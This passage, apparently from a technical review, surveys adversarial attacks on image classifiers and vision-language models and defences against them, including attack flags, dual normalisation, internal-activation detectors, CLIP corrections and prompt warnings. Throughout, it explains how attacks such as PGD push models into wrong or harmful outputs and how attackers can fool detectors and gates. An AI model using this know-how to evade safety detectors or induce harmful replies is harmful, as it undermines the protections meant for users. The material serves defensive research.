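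For example, the one-step attack on the cat-and-dog classifier adds the same score-lowering pattern to every cat and the opposite pattern to every dog. A network could learn to answer "cat" when it finds the first pattern and "dog" when it finds the second, and ignore the animal. This amounts to detecting the attack and reversing the label, the rule that failed in the first section. Similarly, it fails here when an attacker uses any other method, which doesn't leave these patterns.

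Mądry and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10. At larger budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Later researchers found that the failure can also be sudden. A network trained on one-step attacks becomes fairly robust, then its accuracy against PGD falls to near zero within a short stretch of training, while its accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. They call this catastrophic overfitting, and a developer who tests only with the training attack will not notice it.

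Computing the attack from the model's own predicted label keeps the true label from leaking into the perturbation, and taking several smaller steps from a random starting point makes the perturbations too varied to memorise. One step may be enough when the budget is small, because the loss is then nearly linear within it and a single step lands close to where PGD would. At 4/255 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared a final training stage that used one-step attacks with one that used three-step attacks. The three-step version was slightly more robust, with 52.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD against 50.6%, but the one-step version was two points more accurate on clean images.

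### When the vision encoder is fragile

A vision-language model has two large parts to train, the vision encoder and the language model, and it matters which of them is robust. Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA during instruction tuning, when the model learns to follow requests about pictures. They used three-step PGD at 4/255, and by default they updated the language model and the layer that connects it to the vision encoder, but not the encoder. The table gives average scores before and after, with attacks from their strongest method at 8/255.

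| Vision encoder | Adversarial training of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | no | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | no | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With the ordinary encoder, the training nearly halved the caption score on clean images and did not improve it on attacked ones. Malik and colleagues suggest that the training disrupted the match between images and language. The likely reason is that the attack corrupts the vectors the encoder produces, so a language model trained to caption from them can only learn to guess, which also makes it worse at using undamaged vectors. The model was given the correct caption for every attacked image in training, which is more information than any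 flag or warning would provide, and it still could not learn to recover the content.

The AdvXLCLIP-L encoder's own training made it robust, so its vectors still describe the picture fairly well under attack, and the language model can learn to make better use of them. Warnings in the prompt also help somewhat more when the encoder is robust.

The effectiveness of a robust encoder also depends on what it was trained to do. Malik and colleagues tested one that had been adversarially trained only to classify ImageNet images. With it, LLaVA's caption score was 54.3 on clean images and 7.3 on attacked ones, both lower than with FARE. Encoders adversarially trained on images paired with captions did best, presumably because a caption describes much more of an image than a class label does. When Malik and colleagues updated one of these encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L, together with the language model during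 adversarial training, the caption score on attacked images fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

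## Networks that are given a flag for attacked images

Some developers give an adversarially trained network a flag that marks attacked images. The network uses one set of parameters for clean images and another for attacked images, so the flag affects its answer instead of only triggering a rejection. How much this helps depends on how developers trained the network and on where the flag comes from when the network is in use.

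### Two sets of normalisation layers

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations within a standard range. Each layer of a network measures many kinds of feature, called channels, and for each channel batch normalisation computes

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training images, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. After training, the layer instead uses running averages of μ and σ from the training batches.

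Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, suspected that batch normalization goes wrong when a batch mixes clean and attacked images. In their networks, attacked images produced larger means and variances than clean ones. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. An activation of 5 is three standard deviations above the mean for a clean image but only one for an attacked image. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, which match neither kind.

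They therefore gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Both kinds of image shared all the other weights, including the convolutional filters that extract features. During training the flag was always correct, because the researchers knew which images they had attacked. At test time, they ran images through the network using one set of normalisation layers or the other.

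They tested a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and up to 2,000 steps of PGD. The attacker had to make the network output one randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error, so these figures are not comparable with the ImageNet results in the previous section.

| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | one set | 78.9% | – |
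| Attacked only | one set | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | one set | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Both | two sets, clean path | 79.3% | – |
| Both | two sets, attacked path | 64.4% | 38.3% |

Adding clean images to the training nearly halved robust accuracy when the network had one set of layers. With two sets, each path did about as well as a network trained only on its own kind of image. But the effect depends on the perturbation budget, since Xie and Yuille found that at 8/255 a network with one set could also withstand strong attacks.

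Sending a clean image down the attacked path lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points, from 79.3% to 64.4%. Sending an attacked image down the clean path is worse. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a smaller two-path network, a 26-layer ResNet, and attacked it at 8/255. Its clean path labelled 69.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly and none of the attacked ones. When they averaged the outputs of the two paths, with 90% of the weight on the attacked path, accuracy was 57.1% on clean images and 6.3% on attacked ones.

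### The weights behind the flag

The two paths differ in very few parameters. In EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, a second set of normalisation layers increases the parameter count by only 0.5%. This might suggest that a developer could add a small set of parameters for attacked images to an ordinary classifier and switch to it whenever a detector flags an image.

In an experiment close to this, Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on clean images, froze its filters and retrained its normalisation layers on attacked images. The retrained network's accuracy under attack was 0%. When they started from a network trained only on attacked images and retrained its normalisation layers on clean ones, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, within six points of the accuracy from ordinary training.

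A flag can change the network's answer, but only if the weights used with it were trained on attacked images. The flag in the failed experiment was always correct, since every image in the retraining and the test was attacked. It still did not help, probably because filters trained on clean images respond to the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, and rescaling the filters' output does not separate those patterns from the visible content.

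Researchers disagree about which of the switched parameters matter. Xie and Yuille credit the separate means and variances, arguing that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, finds that the gap between the distributions is not very large, and that separating the learned scale and shift, γ and β, matters more than separating the means and variances.

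Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, also found separate statistics unnecessary. They used a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them together with an extra learned vector, the class token, from which it reads off the label. Giving the network one class token for clean images and another for attacked ones worked as well as giving it two sets of normalisation layers. The token is almost literally a flag, but its effect on the answer can depend on what is in the picture, unlike that of the constant the engineer added to the cat-and-dog score in the first section. Rebuffi and colleagues could also blend the two tokens to trade clean accuracy against robustness.

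### Using the flag only in training

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used the two-path design to make classifiers more accurate on clean images rather than to defend them against attacks. They called the method AdvProp. Training on attacked images alone had lowered the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, from 81.7% to 78.2%. In AdvProp training, attacked images go through their own normalisation layers, which the developer deletes before using the network.

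AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, and a larger version, B8, reached 85.5%, a record at the time for a network trained without extra data. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points. The gains were larger on harder pictures, with B7 improving by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and by 4.8 points on a version of ImageNet with the local textures removed. AdvProp makes training take much more computation, which led to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a variant that needs less.

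These gains do not protect the network from attacks. After the developer deletes the extra layers, only the clean path is left, and it got every attacked image wrong in Wang and colleagues' test. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) instead keeps only the layers trained on attacked images and uses them to process every image. Neither method needs a flag at test time.

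### Estimating the flag

A system that keeps both paths has to select one for each image, but the images aren't labeled as attacked or clean. The obvious solution is to use a detector to select the path.

Xie and Yuille's accuracy figures for the two paths can be used to estimate the effect of detector errors, assuming that attacked images on the clean path always get the wrong label. If the detector is right about 90% of clean images and 90% of attacked ones, regardless of how hard they are to classify, the system labels about 77.8% of clean images and 34.5% of attacked ones correctly. With a perfect flag, it would get 79.3% and 38.3%. Estimating the flag therefore lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on clean images and nearly four on attacked ones. This still looks better than sending every image down the attacked path, which would avoid the loss on attacked images but lower clean accuracy by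 15 points.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, built a network that estimates its own flag. It has four sets of normalisation layers, for clean images and for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Before each normalisation step, a small subnetwork called a gate examines the activations and outputs four confidences, g₀ to g₃. The layer then blends the four normalised versions:

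x̂ = g₀·x̂₀ + g₁·x̂₁ + g₂·x̂₂ + g₃·x̂₃

During training, each image goes through the correct set of layers, and the gates learn from the true type of each image. At test time, the network has only the gates' estimates of that type.

Liu and colleagues compared this network with a two-path network that had a learned gate and sent all three kinds of attack down one path. They also tested a network trained on the same kinds of image without a flag. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack tried on it.

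| Network | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 80.6% | 44.9% | 59.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Two paths, learned gate | 79.4% | 44.9% | 20.8% | 40.1% | 20.7% |
| Four paths, learned gates | 80.7% | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The two-path network did worse overall than the network with no flag, because it was so weak against ℓ2 attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet the two-path network did better, scoring 20.0% against 4.6% for the network with no flag. An estimated flag can evidently help or hurt, depending on the data and how finely it distinguishes the attacks.

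The gates often misidentified the type of image. On CIFAR-10, the first gate correctly identified 79.7% of clean images and between 85% and 89% of attacked ones, where guessing among the four types would give 25%. At the nineteenth and last gate, these figures fell to 62.7% and between 63% and 69%. Liu and colleagues did not measure how accurate the network would be if given the true type, so it is unknown how much these errors reduced its accuracy. The reduction may be small, since clean accuracy was still 80.7%.

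The flag also has no setting for attacks that the developers left out of training. When Liu and colleagues left out ℓ2 attacks, accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD fell from 69.5% to 41.8%. Leaving out ℓ1 attacks lowered accuracy against them from 58.5% to 40.9%.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) separates the two kinds of image more completely by training a detector together with two encoders, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. In the first stage of training, the system hides parts of each image and learns to reconstruct the clean version.

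### When the attacker targets the estimate

The calculation with a 90% accurate detector assumed that the attacker ignores the detector. If the attacker can make the detector output "clean" for every attacked image, the system sends them all down the clean path, and accuracy under attack falls from 34.5% to zero. The system would have done better using the attacked path for every image.

An attacker must then find one perturbation that fools both the detector and the clean path, but Carlini and Wagner did this against all ten detectors they examined. If the clean path and its detector together never let a wrong answer through, they would form a robust detector, which Tramèr's theorem shows is nearly as hard to build as the robust classifier that the flag is supposed to provide.

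Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the gates. They computed ordinary adversarial examples, then altered them further to make all the gates misjudge the type of image. The attack partly worked. For instance, the first gate's accuracy on ℓ1 images fell from 85.2% to 48.2%. But the network still labelled between 71% and 73% of the images correctly, and the researchers concluded that it is hard to fool every gate at once.

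That result is weak evidence, because the network did better against this attack than against ordinary PGD, under which it classified between 58.5% and 69.5% of images correctly. An attacker who knows more can still use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed informed attack should never do less damage. The second step probably fooled some of the gates but undid some of the first step's effect on the label. A stronger test would have tried to fool the gates and change the label at the same time.

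The results under the ℓ∞ norm give another reason for doubt. The one-step fast gradient sign method reduced the network's accuracy to 56.0%, while PGD with 1,000 steps reduced it only to 58.1%. A thousand steps should do at least as much damage as one, and when they don't, misleading gradients are often the cause. Liu and colleagues argue that their defence does not depend on misleading gradients, and they included attacks that use no gradients. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 50.9%.

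### Letting the user set the flag

An attacker who can only alter the image cannot change a flag that comes from somewhere else. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, let the user set a number λ between 0 and 1 that tells the network how much to favour robustness over clean accuracy. The training loss is

(1 − λ) · (loss on the clean image) + λ · (loss on the attacked image)

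Ordinary adversarial training fixes λ in advance, but here the training procedure draws a new λ for each image and gives it to the network as an input. Two small subnetworks convert λ into a scale and a shift for each channel, so the user can later change the network's behaviour by changing λ, without retraining.

The first version did clearly worse than networks trained for a single value of λ. Wang and colleagues traced this to normalisation. The normalisation statistics of a network trained with λ = 0 were far from those of one trained with λ = 0.1, while the statistics for all the non-zero values largely overlapped. They therefore used one set of normalisation layers for λ = 0 and another for all other values. They report that, with this change, the single network matched or beat networks trained separately for each value.

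A high λ reflects a general expectation of attacks in the current setting rather than evidence that a particular image was attacked. Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot might raise λ in an unfamiliar or hostile place. The user needs some outside reason to expect an attack, and the network is less accurate on clean images while λ is high.

### Doing without the flag

The two-path design was a response to a problem with batch normalisation, which developers can also solve by replacing the batch normalisation layers. Xie and Yuille tried group normalisation, which computes its statistics from one image at a time. They trained this network on clean and attacked images, and it needed no flag in training or in use. It reached 67.5% accuracy on clean images and 39.0% under attack, slightly better on both than the path for attacked images in their two-path network.

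In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed normalisation altogether. Their 26-layer network correctly labelled 70.1% of clean ImageNet pictures, and 6.3% under the attack that had reduced the clean path to zero. The matching two-path network scored 69.7% on clean pictures with its clean path, and 6.3% under the same attack with the blend that favoured the attacked path. Even with a perfect flag to choose between those two settings for each image, the two-path network would have done no better than the network without normalisation, which had no flag.

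Robust accuracy of 6.3% is low, and a 50-layer version reached only 12.0% under the same attack. But that robustness came from the adversarial training. The same 50-layer design, trained only on clean images, scored 75.0% on clean images and 0% under attack.

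## Traces of an attack inside vision-language models

Two-path networks get their flag from a developer, a gate or a user. When an attack makes a VLM answer wrongly, the model's activations may already provide a flag, if they differ recognisably from those for an ordinary image. Two detectors from 2024 use such differences to find most attacks, but neither changes the answer. Researchers disagree about where in the model the attack takes effect, which partly determines whether a developer could use the differences to correct the answer.

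### Attention on an irrelevant question

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, detect attacks by asking the model a question that has nothing to do with the user's. They ran most of their tests on InstructBLIP, a VLM that passes each image to its language model as 32 vectors, called image tokens. As a language model produces a word, its attention heads set how much each earlier token contributes. The detector uses these weights:

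1. Give the model the image with the question "Is there a clock?"
2. As the model produces the first word of its answer, record the attention on each of the 32 image tokens in each of the 32 layers, keeping only the highest value among a layer's heads. This gives 1,024 numbers.
3. Pass the numbers to a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, which outputs "clean" or "attacked".

It doesn't matter whether the photograph contains a clock. Zhang and colleagues chose a yes/no question because the model's attention follows a more regular pattern on such questions, and attacks visibly disturb that pattern. They trained the classifier on 5,000 photographs from COCO and on attacked versions of them, made with PGD at 8/255 against the language model's output. The table gives results for InstructBLIP with a seven-billion-parameter language model. The false alarm rates are calculated from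 the published precision and recall.

| Test | Attacks caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack, COCO | 96.5% | 1% |
| Same attack at 4/255, COCO | 82.8% | 1% |
| Same attack at 2/255, COCO | 38.2% | 1% |
| Attack on the vision encoder only, COCO | 100% | 10% |
| Same attack, ImageNet | 93.8% | 10% |
| Transfer attack made for commercial models | 100% | 5.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 10% false-alarm rate in the fourth row to the change of attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because false alarms occur on clean images, and a fixed detector gives the same output on a clean image whichever attack is being tested. The clean images or some setting must have differed between the tests. Asking two more irrelevant questions and requiring two alarms out of three reduced the rate to about 1%.

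The signal is strong enough that a decision tree using only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of attacks, though it also flagged 15% of clean images. The detector needs only one extra run of the model per image. But that run is separate from the one that answers the user, so the user still gets a wrong answer unless the system withholds it. None of the tests included an attacker who tried to keep the attention pattern normal.

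### One direction in the hidden states

The detector NEARSIDE uses the same run of the model that answers the user. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, built it for images that make a VLM produce harmful text, so the error here is a harmful reply instead of a wrong label. They take the hidden state E, which is the language model's final-layer vector at the last input token. The model chooses the first word of its reply from this vector. Averaging the differences between attacked and clean inputs gives what they call the attacking direction:

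d = average of (E_attacked − E_clean)

The detector measures how far a new input's hidden state extends along d and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold, which is the average of the same measurement over all the training inputs, clean and attacked.

Huang and colleagues built a set of 4,000 samples for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, each pairing a clean image with an attacked one. They kept a pair only if two other models judged the reply to the clean image harmless and the reply to the attacked one harmful. Every attack in the test had therefore succeeded, but most were still detectable from the models' hidden states. Detection accuracy averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. A check on LLaVA took 0.14 seconds, about 40 times faster than an earlier method that compares the model's replies to several altered copies of the image.

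The results varied a lot between test sets. On one of the MiniGPT-4 sets the detector made no errors, but on one of the LLaVA sets it caught only 43% of attacks. Huang and colleagues show that a different threshold would have raised this to 87.6%, but they found that threshold by looking at the test data.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. The attacked and clean images in each pair get different replies, and the detector uses the vector that the reply comes from. The direction may therefore represent a coming harmful reply rather than an alteration to the image. Attacked images that got harmless replies, and clean images that got harmful ones, could help show which it is. Huang and colleagues found quite a few of both while building the dataset but filtered them out.

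NEARSIDE does not change the model's reply. Its designers suggest that a developer could replace a flagged reply with preset text or purify the image with a diffusion model.

### Following an attack through the layers

If the information is present inside the model, a later layer might already act on it. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM. They tried to make it describe 200 COCO photographs as "A coconut." with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack ran 500 steps of PGD against the vision encoder alone and then 500 against the whole model. The second stage used teacher forcing, in which the model receives the earlier words of the target caption and the attack only has to raise the probability of the next one. This loss could fall to near zero while the model still described the real photograph when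 it wrote its own caption.

To follow the attack through the model, they used the logit lens. This technique takes a vector from any layer, treats it as if it came from the last one, and ranks all 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary by how likely each is to come next. The table shows how far the attack moved "coconut" in this ranking compared with the clean image. A negative number means it moved towards the top. The merger passes the encoder's output to the language model, which the paper calls the decoder.

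| Group | Images | Loss in the encoder stage | "Coconut" in the caption | Change in rank at the merger | Change in rank at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, susceptible | 38 | below 0.5 | yes | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| B, gap | 9 | below 0.5 | no | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| C, resistant | 153 | 0.5 or more | not used to define the group | −3,619 | +1,580 |

At the merger, the attack had moved all three groups towards "coconut". By the final layer, the resistant images had moved back past their starting point, crossing it around layers 15 to 18 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder in every case, and that the decoder then amplifies the corruption for some images and suppresses it for others. If so, the decoder would be correcting the error for some images without any flag that they had been attacked.

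The data support this less well than the summary suggests. The change for group A shrank from 5,724 places at the merger to 3,754 at the final layer, rather than being amplified. The ranks in group A were also around 15,000 at the final layer, although the model then wrote "coconut" for these images, so the measurement evidently does not track what the model is about to write. For group C, the layer data come from a random 50 of the 153 images.

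A larger problem is how the groups were formed. An image is in group C because the attack on the encoder did not get its loss below 0.5. The resistant images therefore differ from the susceptible ones at the encoder by definition, before the decoder runs. Of the 47 images on which the encoder attack succeeded, 38 got captions containing "coconut", so the encoder stage predicts the outcome rather well.

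Group B is the better test of the decoder because the encoder attack succeeded on these images but their captions did not mention coconuts. The decoder did not return "coconut" to below its clean rank. The change at the final layer was −3,232, close to that of group A, but group B contained only nine images.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the merger's vectors, separated groups A and C with an AUROC of 0.858 on attacked images and 0.630 on clean ones. Its labels come from that grouping, so they depend on the encoder-stage loss, which is computed from the same vectors. Arokiaraj and colleagues point this out and call the result suggestive. They also state that their layer measurements are correlational and that they tested one model with one target caption.

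### A rank that never changes

*Corrupted but Correct* reports that, with "A" already in the caption, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next token for all 200 images, both clean and attacked. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this an architectural constant, a step at which the attack cannot influence the language model.

A measurement fault seems more likely. Even without an attack, "coconut" should rank at least slightly differently for a photograph of a truck than for one of a bowl of fruit. If the ranks are identical, the image probably didn't affect them, as would happen if the code computed them from the text alone.

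The figure also conflicts with the near-zero loss that the study set out to explain. If "coconut" ranks 3,488th, at least 3,487 tokens are as likely or likelier, so its probability is at most 1/3,488. The loss on that token is then at least

−ln(1/3,488) ≈ 8.2

The target has three tokens, so if one of them ranks 3,488th, the average loss is at least 2.7 even if the model predicts the other two with certainty. The attack can't have both brought the average loss close to zero and left that token at rank 3,488 under the same conditions.

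### Encoder or decoder

Malik and colleagues argue that these models are vulnerable mainly through their vision encoders. Besides the noise experiments described earlier, they tried to make LLaVA produce chosen captions, using 25 photographs, three target captions for each and 10,000 attack steps. The attack succeeded nearly every time with the ordinary CLIP encoder but mostly failed with their own encoder, which was trained adversarially on captioned images. Their encoder also made OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model, more robust to untargeted attacks.

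This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Malik and colleagues changed the encoder and the outcome changed. But they also trained the language model to work with the new encoder, so the encoder alone may not explain the change. Their attack on LLaVA also succeeded far more often than the attack on Qwen2.5-VL, with at most half the budget but 20 times as many steps as either stage of the Qwen2.5-VL attack. Some of the "resistant" photographs may therefore have needed only a longer attack.

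The two accounts are partly compatible. The encoder may let the perturbation in, and the decoder may still affect how much of it reaches the caption. Activation patching could show how much each contributes. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Arokiaraj and colleagues could not get patching to work with their own code, but *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version that works on four families of VLM, including Qwen3-VL, so this obstacle looks temporary.

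Copying all the clean image vectors into the attacked run just after the encoder would settle nothing. The language model receives the picture only through those vectors, so the clean answer would have to return. The experiment has to leave the corrupted vectors in place and change the decoder:

- Take resistant and susceptible images whose vectors the attack has shifted equally far towards the target.
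- In the run on a resistant image, replace what layers 15 to 18 add with what they add for a susceptible one. If "coconut" now appears in the caption, those layers were suppressing it.
- Make the opposite swap and see whether "coconut" disappears.
- Repeat both with activations from unrelated images, to check that the effect does not come from disturbing the layers in general.

These layers may well matter little. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports patching experiments on three VLM architectures, at layers where the logit lens could read relevant information. Replacing the activations there with those from an image with a different correct answer changed the model's answer in far fewer than 5% of cases. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) applies patching to unattacked images that contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a picture of a blue banana.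 A similar design could work for attacked images.

### Using the signal to correct CLIP

Some methods do use an internal signal to change the answer. The clearest results are for CLIP used as a classifier. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, noticed that cropping, blurring or compressing an attacked image moves its vector in roughly the same direction each time, while the vector of a clean image scatters. Their method, DBD, makes 31 altered copies and keeps the 16 on which CLIP is most certain. It flags the image if the movements agree closely enough, and then computes

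new vector = f + λ · m

where f is the image's original vector and m is the average movement. For flagged images λ is 2.5, and for the rest it is 1, which simply averages the copies. The direction is a good one. On attacked images, its cosine similarity with the direction back to the clean image's vector was about 0.95.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on how far the vector moves. Averaged over 15 datasets and three attack settings, it was 34.8% with λ = 1 for every image and 92.1% with λ = 2.5. Noise alone usually did not go far enough in Roth and colleagues' experiments, and DBD goes further in the same direction.

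A robust accuracy of 92.1% is suspicious, because CLIP labelled only 60.6% of the clean images correctly. The attack is computed from the true label and pushes the vector away from it, so reversing the push can reveal the true label even for an image that CLIP misclassified before the attack. This is another form of the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described. When Liu and colleagues instead computed the attack from CLIP's own answer on the clean image, DBD scored 66.8% on attacked images, against 67.5% for undefended CLIP on clean ones. By this fairer measure, DBD still restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

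The flag contributes little to this. When DBD treated every image as attacked, without using the flag, it correctly labelled 92.1% of attacked images and 58.9% of clean ones. With the flag, it correctly labelled 91.7% and 61.2%. The correction comes from the direction, and the flag prevents it from being applied unnecessarily to some clean images.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, use the signal to decide how strong the correction should be. They add weak noise and then stronger noise to the image and measure how far its vector moves each time:

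r = (movement under strong noise − movement under weak noise) / movement under weak noise

Attacked images tend to have a higher r, which rises with the perturbation budget. The method corrects an image only if r, plus a measure of how much CLIP's answer changes when the image is slightly altered, reaches 0.7. It sets the noise level to 0.03 + 0.042·r. If the movement grows from 0.2 to 0.3, r is 0.5 and the noise level is 0.051. If it grows from 0.1 to 0.4, r is 3 and the noise level is 0.156. The method then averages the vectors of ten copies with that much noise, and moves the original vector to this average and the same distance beyond it.

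One comparison in *ReACT-CLIP* separates detection from correction almost completely. The table shows average accuracy on 12 datasets under PGD. The methods in the first two rows use r alone to decide which images to correct, and at 16/255, r flagged every attacked image.

| Correction | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, flag from r | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
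| Strength set by r, flag from r | 62.5% | 53.8% | 61.8% | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| Strength set by r, full flag | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

Even with perfect detection of the strongest attacks, the system was right on only 10.6% of images when it used the fixed correction. Changing the correction's strength raised this to 60.5%. Undefended CLIP scored 66.5% on clean images and almost zero under attacks of 4/255 or more, so the full method recovers roughly nine in ten of the correct answers lost to the stronger attacks.

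### What these corrections have not faced

In the main tests of both methods, the attacker has full access to CLIP but does not know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which uses a similar signal to decide when to intervene, makes the same assumption and argues that it is realistic because a company can publish its model and keep its defences private. But an attacker who knew about the defence could search for an image whose vector barely moves under noise, or moves towards another wrong class. Such attackers had already defeated the statistic in *The Odds are Odd*, which also relied on noise.

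There is less evidence for VLMs that write their answers. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's hidden states before and after an image change that altered its answer, and finds a small set of directions in which the states differ. While the model is writing, the method reduces the hidden state's component in those directions at selected steps to restore the original answer. It was designed for mild changes such as blur, exposure and JPEG compression, and a developer has to calibrate it for each kind of change. It is much harder to counter an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

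Even a successful result of this kind would need to be compared with a control that uses a random direction. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for published ways of choosing a direction, using accuracy tests on several VLMs, and the scores usually differ by only a few percentage points. Researchers have also removed the components of CLIP that read text, but that defence is meant for misleading words on an image, not perturbations spread across it.

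## Warning a vision-language model and giving it time to reason

Researchers have tried to help attacked VLMs by warning them, instructing them to resist the attacker, giving them more time to reason, and rewording the question. These methods don't change the image or the weights, so they depend on how much of the image's content remains in the vision encoder's output vectors.

### Telling the model about the attack

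*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) attacked LLaVA and then varied the wording of the prompt. One version stated that the image was adversarially perturbed, and another that it might be. For comparison, other versions put a random sentence or string of characters before the ordinary prompt. The strongest attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. With the ordinary prompt, 100 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255 lowered LLaVA's caption score on COCO from 119.0 to 12.5.

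In captioning, the warning of a possible attack helped significantly more than the warning of a definite one, even though the latter was true of every attacked image. Random text helped about as much as the warning of a possible attack. If the model had been using the warnings to correct for the attack, the definite warning should have helped at least as much as the possible one, and random text should not have helped at all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the model pays more attention to its inputs when it struggles to relate them to each other. They seem to have reused the same attacked images with every prompt, so a simpler explanation is that a perturbation fitted to one prompt may work less well with any other, just as it does after someone adds noise to the image.

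When LLaVA answered questions instead, warning it of a possible attack gave the best results, ahead of only rewording the question. Warning it of a definite attack again did worse. But a separate language model had written all the modified questions, so every warning came with some rewording.

Malik and colleagues repeated the captioning test with the stronger ensemble attack from their other experiments. A single Auto-PGD attack uses one reference caption or answer. The ensemble uses several, then attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision. At 8/255, undefended LLaVA answered 12.5% of questions correctly under the single attack and none under the ensemble. When an attack only barely causes a wrong answer, a small change to the prompt may correct it, and the stronger attack leaves fewer such cases. Under the ensemble, the warnings and the random text all gave undefended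 LLaVA only marginal gains. The gains were more useful for models with robust encoders.

The main comparisons in both studies use attacked images. To find out whether a model can use a warning, a researcher would also have to give the warning with clean images, where it is false, and compare its effect with that of an unrelated sentence of the same length. The clean images are needed because a model might respond to any warning by giving vaguer answers. Suppose a warning raised accuracy on attacked images from 10% to 15% and lowered it on clean ones from 70% to 68%. Putting the warning in every prompt would then raise overall accuracy only if more than two in seven images were attacked.

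### Instructions to resist the attacker

A security specification is an instruction in the prompt that tells the model to resist whatever the attacker adds to the input. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave such instructions to o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in text before they answer. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write, for example, that the answer was 42. As the models used more computation to reason, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero.

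A perturbation is much harder to ignore. The tags enclose the attacker's text and leave the arithmetic problem intact outside them, but a perturbation covers the same pixels as the picture. The model can ignore the perturbation and still use the picture only if its encoder has kept the two separate. Zaremba and colleagues list the ability to separate the parts of an input as a precondition that their work does not address.

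McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, therefore compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different amounts of adversarial training:

- LLaVA-1.5 itself has an ordinary CLIP encoder and no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA has a CLIP encoder that its developers briefly retrained on attacked ImageNet pictures, keeping its vectors close to CLIP's originals. This version used a budget of 2/255, half that of the FARE encoder in Malik and colleagues' tests.
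- Delta2-LLaVA has an encoder trained adversarially from the start on captioned images from the web. Its developers also attacked the images during instruction tuning. Both stages used a budget of 8/255.

On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, these models answered 0%, 23% and 61% of questions correctly under attack at 4/255.

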